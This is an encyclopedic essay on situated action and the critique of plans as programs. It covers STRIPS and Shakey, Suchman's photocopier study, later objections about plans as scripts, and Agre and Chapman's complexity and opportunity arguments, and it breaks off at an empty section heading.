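# Situated Action and the Critique of Plans as Programs That Control Behavior

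## What it means for a plan to control behavior

Situated action is the view that people and machines work out their actions in the particular circumstances they meet, and that a plan made beforehand does not settle those actions. The idea took shape in the second half of the 1980s. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, developed it by studying people using an office machine. Philip Agre and David Chapman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it by writing programs, and Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, reached related conclusions by building mobile robots. They all argued against the model that most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) then accepted, in which an intelligent agent first constructs a plan for reaching its goal and then executes it. In this model, the plan controls the agent's behavior much as a program controls a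 computer.

### The plan in psychology

The comparison of plans with computer programs goes back to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (Miller, Galanter and Pribram, 1960), a founding book of cognitive psychology. Behaviorists explained animal behavior by links between stimuli and responses. Opponents such as Edward Tolman answered that a rat in a maze also has an internal map of it. The opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, sides with Tolman but concedes the psychologist Edwin Guthrie's objection that knowing where the food is does not make the rat go to it, so Tolman's theory leaves the animal "buried in thought". The book's problem was how knowledge leads to action or, in the words Bloom quotes from it, "how actions are controlled by an organism's internal representation of its universe".

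The bridge was the plan, which the three psychologists capitalized. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) quotes their definitions at length. They define a Plan as a hierarchy of instructions, a process inside the organism that can control the order of operations, and call it "essentially the same as a program for a computer". A creature executes a Plan when that Plan is controlling the sequence of operations it carries out. An intention is the unfinished part of a Plan whose execution has begun. They also conclude that if a computer program simulates some feature of an organism's behavior, psychologists may treat the program as a theory of the Plan that generated the behavior.

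Miller, Galanter and Pribram built Plans out of a small loop called test-operate-test-exit, or TOTE, which they offered in place of the reflex as the basic unit of behavior. To drive in a nail, for example, a carpenter tests whether its head is flush with the wood, strikes it if it is not, tests again, and leaves the loop when the test succeeds. The striking can itself consist of smaller loops for raising the hammer and bringing it down, and this nesting makes a Plan hierarchical. The Plan specifies which test to apply, what to do when the test fails, and what comes next, but not the number of blows.

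In the book, people usually act on rough, flexible anticipations rather than a rigid script, and work out the details when the time comes. Its opening example is someone who decides, while brushing their teeth, to answer a pile of letters after lunch, without needing to list the correspondents or draft the replies. But Miller and his co-authors used the word "Plan" both for such a sketch and for a complete specification of every operation. In a panel discussion published as *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990), Agre argued that the book conflates two accounts under that word. If an agent retrieves a whole plan from memory, or builds one, and then executes it whole, the plan explains the structure of the behavior, but the agent is almost entirely inflexible. If the agent assembles its plan piece by piece as it acts, the account explains how the agent adapts, but not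 where the structure comes from. Agre allowed that some complicated combination of the two might be consistent, but denied that they could explain the structure and the flexibility at the same time.

### STRIPS and Shakey

AI researchers began with whole plans. In the mid-1960s, a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) started to build Shakey, a robot meant to find its way through a series of rooms, avoid obstacles and push objects from one room to another. A program called STRIPS, first described in a technical note (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), made Shakey's plans. Agre called STRIPS the first system that operated by constructing and executing plans.

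Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, defined its task as a search. The program starts from a model of the world as it is, written as a collection of logical formulas, and looks for a sequence of operators that transforms this model into one in which the goal can be proven true. An operator describes a kind of action, and Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990), in *AI Planning*, give its three parts. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before anyone can apply the operator. The delete list contains the facts that the action makes false, and the add list contains the facts that it makes true. If S is the set of facts that hold now, and S contains all the preconditions of an action a, then the state after a is

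S′ = (S − delete(a)) ∪ add(a).

Any fact that neither list mentions is assumed to stay the same. Planning researchers call this simplification the STRIPS assumption. A plan is an organized collection of operators. It solves the problem if each operator's preconditions hold when that operator is applied and the goal is true after the last one. The planner can check this without acting, by applying the formula repeatedly to its model. Hendler and his co-authors call this check temporal projection.

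In the system described by Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), STRIPS produces a sequence of preprogrammed actions and passes it to another program, PLANEX, which supervises its execution. The work is thus divided between a planner, which constructs the plan, and an executive, which carries it out. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that research on automatic planning continued to pose the problem this way for many years.

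### A plan for three blocks

The usual small example in this literature is the blocks world, which has a table, a few toy blocks, and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. Suppose that blocks A, B and C are on the table with nothing on them and that the hand is empty. In STRIPS notation, the initial state is Ontable(A), Ontable(B), Ontable(C), Clear(A), Clear(B), Clear(C), Handempty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, written On(A, B) and On(B, C), and three operators are enough to reach it.

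- Pickup(x) requires Ontable(x), Clear(x) and Handempty. It deletes all three and adds Holding(x).
- Stack(x, y) requires Holding(x) and Clear(y). It deletes both and adds On(x, y), Clear(x) and Handempty.
- Unstack(x, y) requires On(x, y), Clear(x) and Handempty. It deletes all three and adds Holding(x) and Clear(y).

The planner can work backward from the goal. Only Stack adds an On fact, so the plan must contain Stack(A, B) and Stack(B, C). If Stack(A, B) comes last, then just before it the hand must hold A, B must be clear, and B must already be on C. Pickup(A) puts A in the hand. Before Pickup(A), five facts must hold: On(B, C), Clear(B), Ontable(A), Clear(A) and Handempty. Stack(B, C) supplies On(B, C), Clear(B) and Handempty, provided the hand holds B and C is clear. Pickup(B) puts B in the hand, and the remaining conditions are true at the start. In forward order, the plan is Pickup(B),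 Stack(B, C), Pickup(A), Stack(A, B).

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pickup(B) | Holding(B), Ontable(A), Ontable(C), Clear(A), Clear(C) |
| 2 | Stack(B, C) | On(B, C), Ontable(A), Ontable(C), Clear(A), Clear(B), Handempty |
| 3 | Pickup(A) | Holding(A), On(B, C), Ontable(C), Clear(B) |
| 4 | Stack(A, B) | On(A, B), On(B, C), Ontable(C), Clear(A), Handempty |

The order matters because a planner that dealt with On(A, B) first would put A on B, find B covered, and have to take A off again. STRIPS treated joint goals one after another and then checked whether all of them still held, so an unlucky order could add redundant steps to its plans.

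The executive goes down the table one line at a time. It performs Pickup(B), then Stack(B, C), and moves to the third line. Suppose someone then lifts B off C and sets it on A. The third line is Pickup(A), which requires Clear(A), and A is no longer clear. The executive stops and hands the problem back to the planner. The planner takes the current situation as the new initial state, keeps the old goal, and returns a new plan: Unstack(B, A), Stack(B, C), Pickup(A), Stack(A, B). The executive starts this plan from its first line. This is replanning, which Hendler and colleagues describe as beginning when a planner recognizes a mismatch between the expected and actual states of the world.

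An executive that checks only the next action's preconditions can finish a plan without reaching the goal. If the intruder puts B back on the table instead of on A, every precondition of Pickup(A) still holds, and so does every precondition of Stack(A, B) after it. The executive would carry out both steps and leave A on B and B on the table, with the goal unmet. To catch the error, it has to check all five facts that the backward search found, including On(B, C), before the third step. PLANEX made this wider kind of check. It compared its model of the world with what the SRI group called the kernel of the plan, the conditions that must hold at a given point for the remaining steps to reach the goal.

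### Control, and what monitoring adds to it

Agre and Chapman (1988), two critics of the model, give its sharpest statement in *What are plans for?*. They call it the plan-as-program view because it treats using a plan as running a program. In this view, an executive steps through the plan mechanically, performing its basic actions and monitoring whatever conditions the planner has specified. The executive has no information about blocks or rooms beyond what the plan contains, and it does not add, replace or reorder steps. If it runs into trouble, it "gives up and returns control to the planner". The planner may produce the plan by search or from a library of old cases, with or without special knowledge of the domain.

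In the example, the robot picks up A at the third step because Pickup(A) is third in the plan. The plan "controls" behavior in the sense that, as long as the monitored conditions hold, the plan and a marker for the current line determine the next action, and no other feature of the situation affects it. This can produce odd results even when an unexpected change helps the robot. If the intruder had put A on top of B after the second step, the tower would have been complete. But Pickup(A) requires A to be on the table, so an executive that checks only the next action would have stopped as if something had gone wrong, and the planner would have had to run again to establish that nothing was left to do.

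Robot builders gave this division of labor a standard form. Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that until about 1985 the dominant view split the control of a mobile robot into sensing, planning and execution. The sensing system turned camera or sonar readings into a model of the world, the planner turned the model and a goal into a plan, and the execution system turned the plan into movements. People in the field call this sense-model-plan-act, or sense-plan-act for short. Information flowed through the sequence in one direction. On this view, executing a plan was easy, and therefore uninteresting, compared with generating one, and whatever intelligence the robot had was in the planner. Gat also recalls that when an unexpected outcome left the later steps of a plan running in the wrong context, researchers had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop button.

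Planning researchers did take the world into account. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey, said that a program solving a formal problem is essentially done once it has a plan, whereas a robot has to treat execution as a major part of every task. In a film from SRI, Charley Rosen, the founder of SRI's AI laboratory, sneaks in wearing a cloak and moves the boxes while Shakey is carrying out a plan. Shakey's execution program, PLANEX, recovered using information that the planner, STRIPS, had saved when it constructed the plan.

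Suchman sets out the limits of this monitoring. PLANEX tracked the execution of the plan rather than the robot's actual movements, because its designers assumed that once a step had been executed, the robot had done the corresponding thing. The program added a margin of error to the recorded position for each movement, and when the accumulated error grew large enough, another part of the program took a camera reading to locate Shakey. Earl Sacerdoti, who built a later SRI planner called NOAH, judged this approach inadequate for richer tasks. NOAH gave instructions to a human apprentice working on a machine and asked after each one whether the apprentice had done it. It treated a yes as proof that the apprentice had understood the instruction and carried it out, and it answered a no with a more detailed instruction. The apprentice could also report that a step was impossible, in which case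 NOAH had to find out where its model of the situation had gone wrong.

Monitoring of this kind makes a planner much more useful, but it does not change the model. The planner still determines in advance what counts as trouble, and the remedy is a corrected plan. Agre and Chapman point out that in systems that alternate between planning and execution, the plan still specifies an ideal course of events and the executive must still make the world conform to it. Hendler and his co-authors also describe writing likely surprises into the plan beforehand, such as a wait for the light to turn green before the robot crosses the street. This moves even more of the decisions to planning time.

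Suchman denies that plans determine what people do. She holds that a plan is one of the things people consult and talk about as they find their way through a situation, so her evidence has to come from observing them. Agre and Chapman ask what any agent, human or artificial, needs in order to use a plan. They give four reasons why mechanical execution cannot be enough, and they compare using a plan to following instructions in ordinary language, which the user has to interpret on the spot. Brooks's critique is about engineering. He proposed building robots out of layers that connect sensing directly to movement, with no planner in between, and the test of that proposal is how well the robots work, regardless of what is true of people.

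## Suchman's account of plans as resources for action

Lucy Suchman set out her case against the planning model in a doctoral thesis in anthropology, which Xerox issued as a report in 1985 and Cambridge University Press published as a book in 1987. *Plans and Situated Actions* opens with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's comparison of two ways of crossing the sea. A European navigator charts a course in advance and relates every later move to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before he responds. A navigator from Truk (now Chuuk), in Micronesia, sets out with a destination but no charted course. He steers by the wind, the waves, the current, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course.

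In the chapter *Plans*, Suchman argues that action is essentially Trukese, "however planned or unplanned" it may be. Like the Trukese navigator, a European with a chart steers by what he meets on the way. She is disputing Gladwin's remark, which opens the chapter, that the European can carry out his plan almost mechanically once he has it and his equipment. The European's advantage is that he can explain his actions by citing his plan. Suchman thinks this has led scientists to mistake the plan for the process that steers the boat.

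Gladwin's comparison makes the thesis vivid but is poor evidence for it. Because it contrasts two practices, readers can easily conclude that some people plan while others improvise, which is not what Suchman means. A navigator who cannot describe his course may also be following a method he has never put into words. Her argument has to rest on what happens when people use descriptions of action.

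### Why a plan cannot specify the action

Suchman draws on ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that Harold Garfinkel founded to study how people make sense of one another's conduct in everyday life. In one of his experiments, students discussed personal problems with a counselor in another room, asking only yes-or-no questions. The counselor answered at random, but the students still found advice in the replies. When a reply contradicted an earlier one, they supposed that the counselor had since learned more or had some deeper purpose, and they reinterpreted the earlier replies. Garfinkel called this the documentary method of interpretation. People treat each remark as evidence of an underlying pattern and use that pattern to interpret the next one.

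Suchman starts her argument about plans by observing that any description of an action leaves out most of what someone has to do to carry it out. She borrows an example from the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle. A man shops from a list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. When they leave the store, their lists are identical. The man used his list to decide what to buy, and the detective's list records what he bought, but neither describes how he found the beans, which aisle he took first, or how he chose between brands. Adding the aisles to the list would still leave out how to recognize the right shelf.

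The meaning of a description also depends on where and when someone uses it. Linguists call words such as "here", "now" and "this" indexical, because a listener has to know the situation to tell what they refer to. Ethnomethodologists extend the point to descriptions in general. The photocopier that Suchman studied displayed an instruction to place "all of your originals" in the automatic feeder. For one user that meant a single page and for another a whole report, and each had to work out which papers counted. The objects can also clarify the words. One user struggled with a latch while a partner read out the instruction to lift "up and to the left", until a picture on the display made it clear that the whole assembly had to move. Another pair pushed a latch down, were startled when the machine began to open, and only then understood what the instruction meant. Adding further instructions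 would not remove this dependence, because the user would have to interpret those too, a regress familiar from the philosophy of rules.

*Plans and Situated Actions* concludes from these two points that a plan cannot specify the action it describes. AI researchers treated plans as models of action. In the strict sense, a model has the same structure as the thing it represents, as a model of the DNA molecule does. If a plan were such a model, its goals, preconditions and consequences would correspond to the parts of the action and the relations between them. Suchman instead compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveler will see it. The traveler has to work out on the spot how the map corresponds to the terrain, and cannot learn this from the map alone. The map also does not control where the traveler goes, since two people can use the same one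 to walk in opposite directions.

A plan can still be useful before the action. Suchman describes a canoeist who stops above a stretch of rapids and plans to keep left, pass between two large rocks, and then pull hard to the right. Once the canoe is in the current, the canoeist has to respond to the water and falls back on practiced skill. Buteau's *Lessons from Lucy Suchman* quotes the book as saying that the plan's purpose is "not to get your canoe through the rapids" but to orient the paddler. The plan does affect the descent, since a canoeist who has decided to keep left enters the rapids at a different point from one who has not. It does so by preparing the canoeist to use skills that it does not describe.

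After acting, people can use the plan to account for what they did. Suchman takes an example from Ronald Amerine and Jack Bilmes, who watched third-graders carry out science experiments from instructions. The class had two equivalent pans of water. After one child failed with one pan and another succeeded with the other, the children decided that the successful pan was "luckier", and they eventually stopped using the other one. The scientific explanation doesn't involve luck, so a report of the experiment treats the choice of pan as noise. When the experiment works, the instructions can serve as a description of what the children did, even though the children did a great deal that isn't in the instructions. On Suchman's account, plans used in hindsight likewise leave out the improvisation and make the action look as though it simply followed from the plan.

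These arguments do not yet refute the planning model, because its defenders agree that plans leave out detail. Miller, Galanter and Pribram's letter-writer had only a sketch of the afternoon's work, and STRIPS left Shakey's movements to preprogrammed actions. A defender can say that further programs supply whatever the plan omits, and the psychologists Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon later argued against Suchman that symbolic models can account for situated action. So far she has shown that a plan does not by itself determine what someone does. To find out what else is involved, she had to watch people using a plan.

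### A photocopier with a plan

In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), the second edition of her book, Suchman recalls how the study began. She came to Xerox's research center in 1979. Customer service managers then reported that users found a new, feature-rich photocopier "too complicated", although its advertisement showed a figure in a scientist's white coat and promised that they only had to press a green button. Suchman spent about twenty hours in offices watching new users, who were visibly confused. She couldn't tell what was going wrong either, which convinced her that she needed video recordings. When she and her colleagues installed one of the machines at the research center, scientists and engineers had trouble with it too. She concluded that users struggled because they were unfamiliar with this particular machine, not because they lacked technical knowledge, and that no improvement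 in the instructions would spare people the work of making sense of it.

Her colleagues tried to solve the problem with an "expert help system", a computer-based adviser attached to the copier. The user first answered questions on a display about whether the document was bound, how many copies to make, and whether they should be two-sided. The program treated the answers as a statement of the user's goal and selected a plan for reaching it. It then presented the plan a few instructions at a time, with drawings. The last instruction on each display was for an action that the machine could detect, such as closing a cover or selecting Start, which brought up the next display. The designers assumed that a user who was following the instructions was following the plan, so each detected action would show how much of the plan the user had completed.

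At each check, the program started from the last step and tested whether that step's conditions held. If one did not, the program went back to the step that would satisfy it and displayed the instructions for that step. It could therefore skip anything the user had already done. Two users who repeated a job to make smaller copies went straight to the Start button, because their document was still on the glass and the cover was still closed. They noticed nothing unusual, which Suchman counts as a success of the design. But the program detected only that the cover was closed and had no information about whether there was a document underneath.

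Suchman recorded people using the system for the first time. She chose tasks that had given new users trouble in offices, then left the participants alone with the machine. She encouraged them to work in pairs, and some did. Two people who share a job that either could do alone have to tell each other what they think is happening, what they have done and what remains. Their conversation gave her a record of their reasoning without her prompting it.

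Suchman arranged her transcripts in four columns. One outer column contains what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the other contains the designers' rationale for the machine's behavior. The two middle columns contain the user actions that changed the machine's state and the displays, noises and copies that the machine produced. Only the events in these middle columns were available to both the users and the machine. With this layout, she could find the point at which the users' understanding of the job diverged from the program's plan for it, even if neither the users nor the program had detected a problem.

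### A false alarm and a garden path

One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. A bound document cannot go through the automatic feeder, so the plan was for the users to copy each page once on the glass to make a loose master copy, then put the loose pages in the feeder, where the machine would make the five sets. An introductory display explained this, but the pair did not take it in. When they had copied the first page, a single sheet came out, and the display changed to the instruction for removing the original from the glass. One of them objected that they were supposed to have five copies and had only one. The other checked the output tray and asked what to do next, and there was a long pause while both studied the display.

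The plan called for a single sheet at this stage, and the display gave the correct next step. But the users wanted to know how to fix a result they thought was faulty, and the machine could not detect that question. They guessed that it would make the other four copies by itself. When they had finished the master copy, the remaining instruction was to lower the feeder, which would have taken them to the second part of the job. They believed the procedure was over, so this step seemed unimportant to them, which Suchman compares to putting away the bowls after baking a cake. They waited, and after eleven seconds of silence they decided they would have to go through the whole procedure five times. Suchman calls this kind of trouble a false alarm, because the users' misconception leads them to find an error in actions that were correct.

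In the other kind of trouble, the garden path, users make an error and the machine's response hides it. One pair wanted four one-sided copies of a loose three-page document. With earlier copiers, people had placed pages on the glass one at a time. This machine required them to load all the pages into the feeder together. The display showed this instruction, but there is no sign that the pair consulted it. The job went as follows in Suchman's four columns, with the pair's conversation paraphrased.

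| Not available to the machine | Available to the machine | Available to the user | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users think they should copy one page at a time | A page goes into the feeder | Instruction to press Start | Ready to print |
| They look for the Start button and find it on the display | A user selects Start | Four copies, then an instruction to remove the originals | Job complete |
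| One asks whether it has made four of the first page, and looks at the display | | The same display, which states that the copies have been made | |
| She holds the second page over the feeder and asks whether it is time to put it in | The first page comes out | Instruction to remove the copies | Originals removed |
| She goes on to the second page | A page goes into the feeder | Instruction to remove the originals, again | Originals still in the feeder |

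The instruction to press Start had two compatible meanings. The user meant to make four copies of page one, while the program was set to make four copies of whatever was in the feeder. Every display up to that point fitted both meanings, and the statement that "the copies have been made" even seemed to answer her question with a yes. The difference became apparent only when she loaded the second page. She was starting the next round, but the program processed this as undoing the step she had just completed. She explained the repeated instruction by saying that she had moved the original and put in the second one. After that, neither she nor the program could continue until the other acted.

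Suchman traces both kinds of trouble to habits that people bring from conversation. They expect whatever follows their action to be a response to it. They take a new instruction as a sign that the last action was right, and silence as a sign that something is missing. They take a repeated instruction to mean that they should repeat the action or that they did it badly. On this machine, a repetition could also mean that they had just undone an earlier step, which has no close parallel in human conversation. Several pairs, told to slide a small cover to the left, shut the entire assembly instead, which returned the program to the instruction for opening it. One pair took the change of display as confirmation that they had closed the cover correctly, although one member admitted, "I just banged it down". Like Garfinkel's students, these users assumed that a sensible adviser was behind responses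 that did not come from an understanding of their problem.

People in conversation usually catch such mistakes quickly. Suchman cites a medical interview in which a doctor asked a patient about palpitations, and the patient replied that her feet did not hurt but sometimes swelled. The doctor could tell from the answer that she did not know the word, and explained it in the next sentence. The photocopier's users showed their misunderstandings just as clearly. The woman with the three-page document said aloud that the machine had made four copies of the first page, but her words fell in the column for actions the machine could not detect.

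### What the recordings can show

Suchman describes her method as a kind of uncontrolled experimentation. She chose the tasks but did not vary the conditions or sort the users' behavior into categories fixed in advance. Her data cannot establish how often people run into false alarms or garden paths, whether this help system worked better than a printed manual, or how experienced users behave. She later described the study as being about "instructed action" rather than about operating machines during ordinary office work.

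Even a few recordings can refute a general claim. The help system's designers assumed that they could infer a user's place in the plan from changes in the machine's state, and one clear garden path is enough to show that this inference can fail. The recordings also show why it failed, because they preserve both what the machine detected and what the users were trying to do. Other researchers can watch the tapes and dispute Suchman's reading of them, which they could not do with an anthropologist's field notes. Her reading still requires judgment, because she infers what a user had in mind from talk and gesture, and other competent observers are equally able to do this.

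Engineers could have fixed some of these faults. Suchman concedes that a program could have tested whether the feeder contained more than one page, but she says this would not affect the basic point, because an observer learns what users intend from what they say. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, writes that when machines fail to interact intelligently with people, one can either blame a shortage of computing power or conclude that cognitive science was wrong about how people and machines compare. The photocopier study alone cannot settle which is right, because a machine that could hear and understand its users would have had the evidence this one lacked. Suchman's more durable finding is that matching actions to a stored plan could not replace that evidence, even for a task with few possible goals and a largely fixed order of steps.

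The recordings count strongly against treating an instruction as a program that its reader runs, but much less against the idea that people act on partial plans of their own. The plan in the photocopier belonged to its designers, and the users had to discover it from the instructions. Users who misread it, ignored it or departed from it may still have been controlled by plans of their own. The garden path could even support a planning theorist, who would say that the woman at the feeder was executing a different plan from the program's. She believed that she had to copy the pages one by one, and Suchman observes that this belief supplied her next action before any instruction appeared. Suchman can answer that the woman kept looking to the display for confirmation and adjusted her reading of it as she went, so whatever plan she had was not enough by itself. But Miller, Galanter and Pribram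 described a person acting on a sketch in the same way.

### When a plan binds like a script

In 1997, two researchers who studied cooperative work objected that Suchman's comparison of plans to maps did not account for many of the plans used in organizations. A traveler who takes a different road from the one marked on a map has broken no rule and owes nobody an explanation, but many organizational plans do not leave people this free.

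Kjeld Schmidt, in "Of maps and scripts", argued that some plans do serve as maps, but that others work more like scripts, which specify what has to happen next. One of his examples was the kanban system, in which factories control production with cards that travel with containers of parts. When workers use up a container, its card goes back to the people who make those parts and serves as the order for more. They don't have to consider what the rest of the factory needs, because someone worked out those dependencies when setting up the system. This account still differs from the plan-as-program view, because people can override the cards when conditions fall outside what the system was built to handle, and they need judgment to recognize when that has happened. Ordinarily, though, they follow the card without deciding afresh what to produce, and calling the card a resource does not explain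 why.

Jakob Bardram reached a related conclusion in "Plans as Situated Action", a study of a Danish hospital. Treating a patient can involve several departments whose staff seldom meet, and plans for examinations and treatment let each department prepare for what the others will do. Staff revise these plans as results come in and patients' conditions change, so the plans do not control the hospital's work as a program controls a computer, but the staff could hardly do the work without them. Bardram therefore treated making and changing plans as part of situated action, and argued that designers should support planning instead of building systems that either enforce a plan or do without one.

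Some of the plans and rules Suchman describes are binding. In a courtroom, only the examining lawyer may ask questions, and the witness has to answer. In everyday conversation, people can stay silent when someone calls their name, but others will draw conclusions from their silence. *Plans and Situated Actions* calls the courtroom's rules "a resource for social order, not a recipe", because the participants still have to settle what counts as a question and when an answer is complete. A resource in her sense can therefore carry obligations, since a rule can leave open exactly what people do and still make them answerable for departing from it.

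Suchman (2011) later made this explicit in *Practice and its Overflows*, a study of an airport's coordination center. She describes a schedule that staff use to organize their work as it goes along, and that also prescribes how the work should turn out. A departure entered for 9:40, for example, helps staff judge where an aircraft should be at 9:15. Unlike a map, which doesn't make it wrong for a traveler to arrive by another route, the schedule also makes a 10:00 departure late, and someone may have to explain the delay.

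Schmidt's objection therefore weakens the map comparison more than it weakens Suchman's main claim. A kanban card does not specify how a worker makes the parts, and a schedule does not specify how a crew gets an aircraft ready in the rain. Both depend on skills and decisions that they leave out. But calling a plan a "resource" is not enough to predict how closely people will follow it. We also need to know who may change it, what the consequences of departing from it are, and how many of the decisions someone has already made. The canoeist can abandon a route at once without affecting anyone else, whereas a nurse who drops an examination from a treatment plan affects several other people's work and may have to justify the change.

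By 2007, many readers had taken Suchman to mean that people do not really plan. She left the original text almost unaltered in the second edition, but added notes on wording that had caused problems she had not foreseen. In these notes, she restates her thesis as the claim that plans presuppose forms of action they cannot fully specify. The new chapter *Plans, Scripts, and Other Ordering Devices* describes planning as itself a situated activity, with its own practices and products. People make plans at particular times and places, use them and argue over them, and she asks researchers to study how they do it. On this view, people's planning is part of what needs to be explained, and the mistake is to suppose that a plan exists before the action and determines it.

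This clarification answers the misreading, but it does not explain how consulting a plan changes what someone does next. Suchman had acknowledged this gap in 1985, when she wrote that people somehow direct their actions according to what a situation means to them, and called how they do so "the outstanding problem". An anthropologist can describe what people do with plans without solving that problem, but Agre and Chapman, whose plan-as-communication view has much in common with hers, could not set it aside in the same way because they wanted to build programs that act.

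## Agre and Chapman's case against plans as programs

Before he argued against planners, David Chapman built one as a master's student at MIT, to serve as a component of a larger problem-solving program. He decided to copy Sacerdoti's NOAH because he had heard that it was the state of the art. After four readings and three misconceived versions, he had a working planner but did not understand why it worked. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, therefore reduced the method to a program called TWEAK, which was simple enough to prove theorems about. Those theorems, published in a journal in 1987, became the first of four objections that Agre and Chapman raised against the plan-as-program view. Suchman had introduced them to ethnomethodology, and their conclusions resemble hers, but they also had to work out what a machine would need to use a plan.

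### The cost of finding a plan

If a plan is a program, making plans is automatic programming, and Agre and Chapman object that no general method for doing this can be efficient. The planner TWEAK builds a plan by adding steps and constraints, and leaves two steps unordered until there is a reason to put one first. Chapman proved that every plan TWEAK returns solves its problem, and that TWEAK finds a plan whenever one exists. When none exists, it may search forever.

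Chapman then proved that no planner for the same class of problems can avoid this. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. He described such a machine as a planning problem, with facts for the symbols on the tape, an operator for each of the machine's rules, and the goal that the machine has halted. A plan that reaches this goal lists the steps of a run that halts. A planner that could always tell whether a plan exists could therefore tell whether any given program will halt, and Alan Turing had proved that no program can do that. Chapman warned that his theorem is weaker than it looks. The proof needs infinitely many initial facts to describe the tape, and the difficulty comes from how long a plan may have to be, since building these plans takes no backtracking.

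More realistic actions cause a different problem. In TWEAK's notation, an action always has the same effects. Suppose instead that each block has room for two others on top, so that putting something on block D uses up one place. In an unfinished plan, the robot must put A, B and C on D in any order. TWEAK checks whether any single step could spoil another, and none can, because after any one step there is still room for the next. But two of the steps together fill D, so the third must fail. To catch this, a planner has to consider whole sets of steps or every possible order, and ten unordered steps have 3,628,800 orders. Chapman proved that once effects can depend on the situation, checking whether a fact must hold after a partly ordered plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable as plans grow. Kambhampati and Nau's *On the nature and role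 of modal truth criteria in planning* later corrected part of his analysis, but the part that TWEAK relies on still holds.

In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) removed the infinities by considering only STRIPS problems with a fixed, finite list of facts, each either true or false. A planner can always settle such a problem eventually because there are finitely many states, but 20 facts already allow about a million states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, which computer scientists generally assume are harder than NP-complete problems. The result holds even if every operator has at most two preconditions and two effects, fewer than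 Pickup has in the blocks world.

All these results concern the worst case. They show that no efficient method solves every problem the notation can express, and the proofs construct problems that mimic a computer. They don't show how often a robot or a delivery company meets such a problem. Someone rearranging 100 blocks can put them all on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, which takes fewer than 200 moves and no search. Bylander shows that a slightly modified blocks world belongs to a class of problems that a planner can always solve quickly. Finding the shortest sequence of moves is NP-hard, but a few extra moves are usually acceptable for a robot.

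Chapman saw this gap himself. He suspected that practical problems would not turn out to be easy, but he wrote that "the issue is an empirical one". He also examined several domains and found a different efficient test for each. That limits the objection a good deal, since a planner can use special knowledge of a single domain to produce plans-as-programs for it.

The results also give no advantage to agents that decide one step at a time. Bylander points out that they apply whether the planner is deliberative, reactive or case-based, so an improvising agent cannot reliably solve the hard problems either. Both improvising agents and planners can give up the guarantee of success. Drew McDermott, a planning researcher at Yale, argued similarly in an invited talk in 1991. He agreed that the classical problem was intractable, but said that "a little bit of it pays off". For example, a robot with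 a map can work out a route with little computation. The complexity results rule out a general planner that always succeeds quickly, but few people need one.

### Closed doors and nearby pens

The early planners worked in simulated worlds where nothing happened unless the robot did it. Outside those worlds, other agents move things, and a plan that was correct when it was made can stop being correct. Agre and Chapman divide the reasons for changing a plan into contingencies and opportunities. Suppose someone is going to the kitchen for a pen. Finding the kitchen door closed is a contingency, because it blocks the plan. Passing another pen on a desk along the way is an opportunity, because it makes the rest of the plan unnecessary.

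An executive can detect the closed door by checking the preconditions of the next step. But this check misses some contingencies, since people can put their pants on over their shoes without violating any precondition. The pen on the desk is even harder to detect, because no step of the plan mentions the desk, every precondition still holds, and an enormous range of other things could be an opportunity on some occasion. An executive would have to stop whenever continuing no longer made sense, and to judge that, it would need to know about as much as the planner.

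Planning researchers already had two answers to changing circumstances. One was replanning, which Agre and Chapman call interleaved planning because the system alternates between planning and execution. They complain that such a system replans only after a breakdown, like a driver who changes direction only after the car hits something. This is a little unfair to PLANEX, which could catch some failures well before they happened. But PLANEX checked only for facts that the existing plan needed. An executive could also check for facts that would make a better plan possible, such as a pen within reach, but only if the planner had recorded them in advance.

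The other answer was a contingent plan, with a branch for each thing that might happen. Chapman had recommended this in 1985. He argued that the real world "has tigers in it" and that replanning after meeting one would be too late. A branch works only for an uncertainty that the planner foresees and the executive can detect. The number of branches also grows quickly. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties give 1,024 combinations.

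Kristian Hammond's group at the University of Chicago worked on opportunities directly. *Planning in an Open World* (Marks, Hammond and Converse, 1989) describes TRUCKER, a program that simulates the dispatcher of a parcel service in Chicago. Customers phone in orders during the day, so the program cannot plan all the driving in advance. For each new order, TRUCKER attaches a note to its memory of the pickup and delivery addresses. A truck on another job already has to recognize the places it passes in order to navigate. When it recognizes an address with a note, the program considers merging the two jobs, and if they fit together it stores the combined route for later use. The note takes almost no computation before then, because the program doesn't look at it until a truck reaches the address.

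*Opportunistic Memory* (Hammond, 1989) describes the general method. When the planner cannot yet pursue a goal, it considers what might make the goal achievable and stores the goal in memory with those conditions, so that perceiving the opportunity brings the goal back. *Learning from Opportunities* (Hammond et al.) treats a lucky find, like a failure, as something to learn from, since in both cases the planner's expectations were wrong.

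TRUCKER handles the pen on the desk better than replanning does, but only in a simulated city where most opportunities are addresses. *Noticing Opportunities in a Rich Environment* describes the difficulty that remains in more complex environments, where an agent may have thousands of plans that might apply and a great many features of the environment could matter to them.

However, the program does not support the plan-as-program view. The part of TRUCKER that carries out deliveries can consult goals outside the current plan and reorder or drop steps, which a mechanical executive is not allowed to do. Marks and colleagues also reject the opposite extreme, arguing that a dispatcher who constantly issued new instructions based only on where the trucks were and who had called last would get very few parcels delivered. Their program keeps a tentative sequence of stops, computes the route to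 each stop when a truck is ready to leave, and lets the driver deal with the individual blocks.

### How much a plan has to spell out

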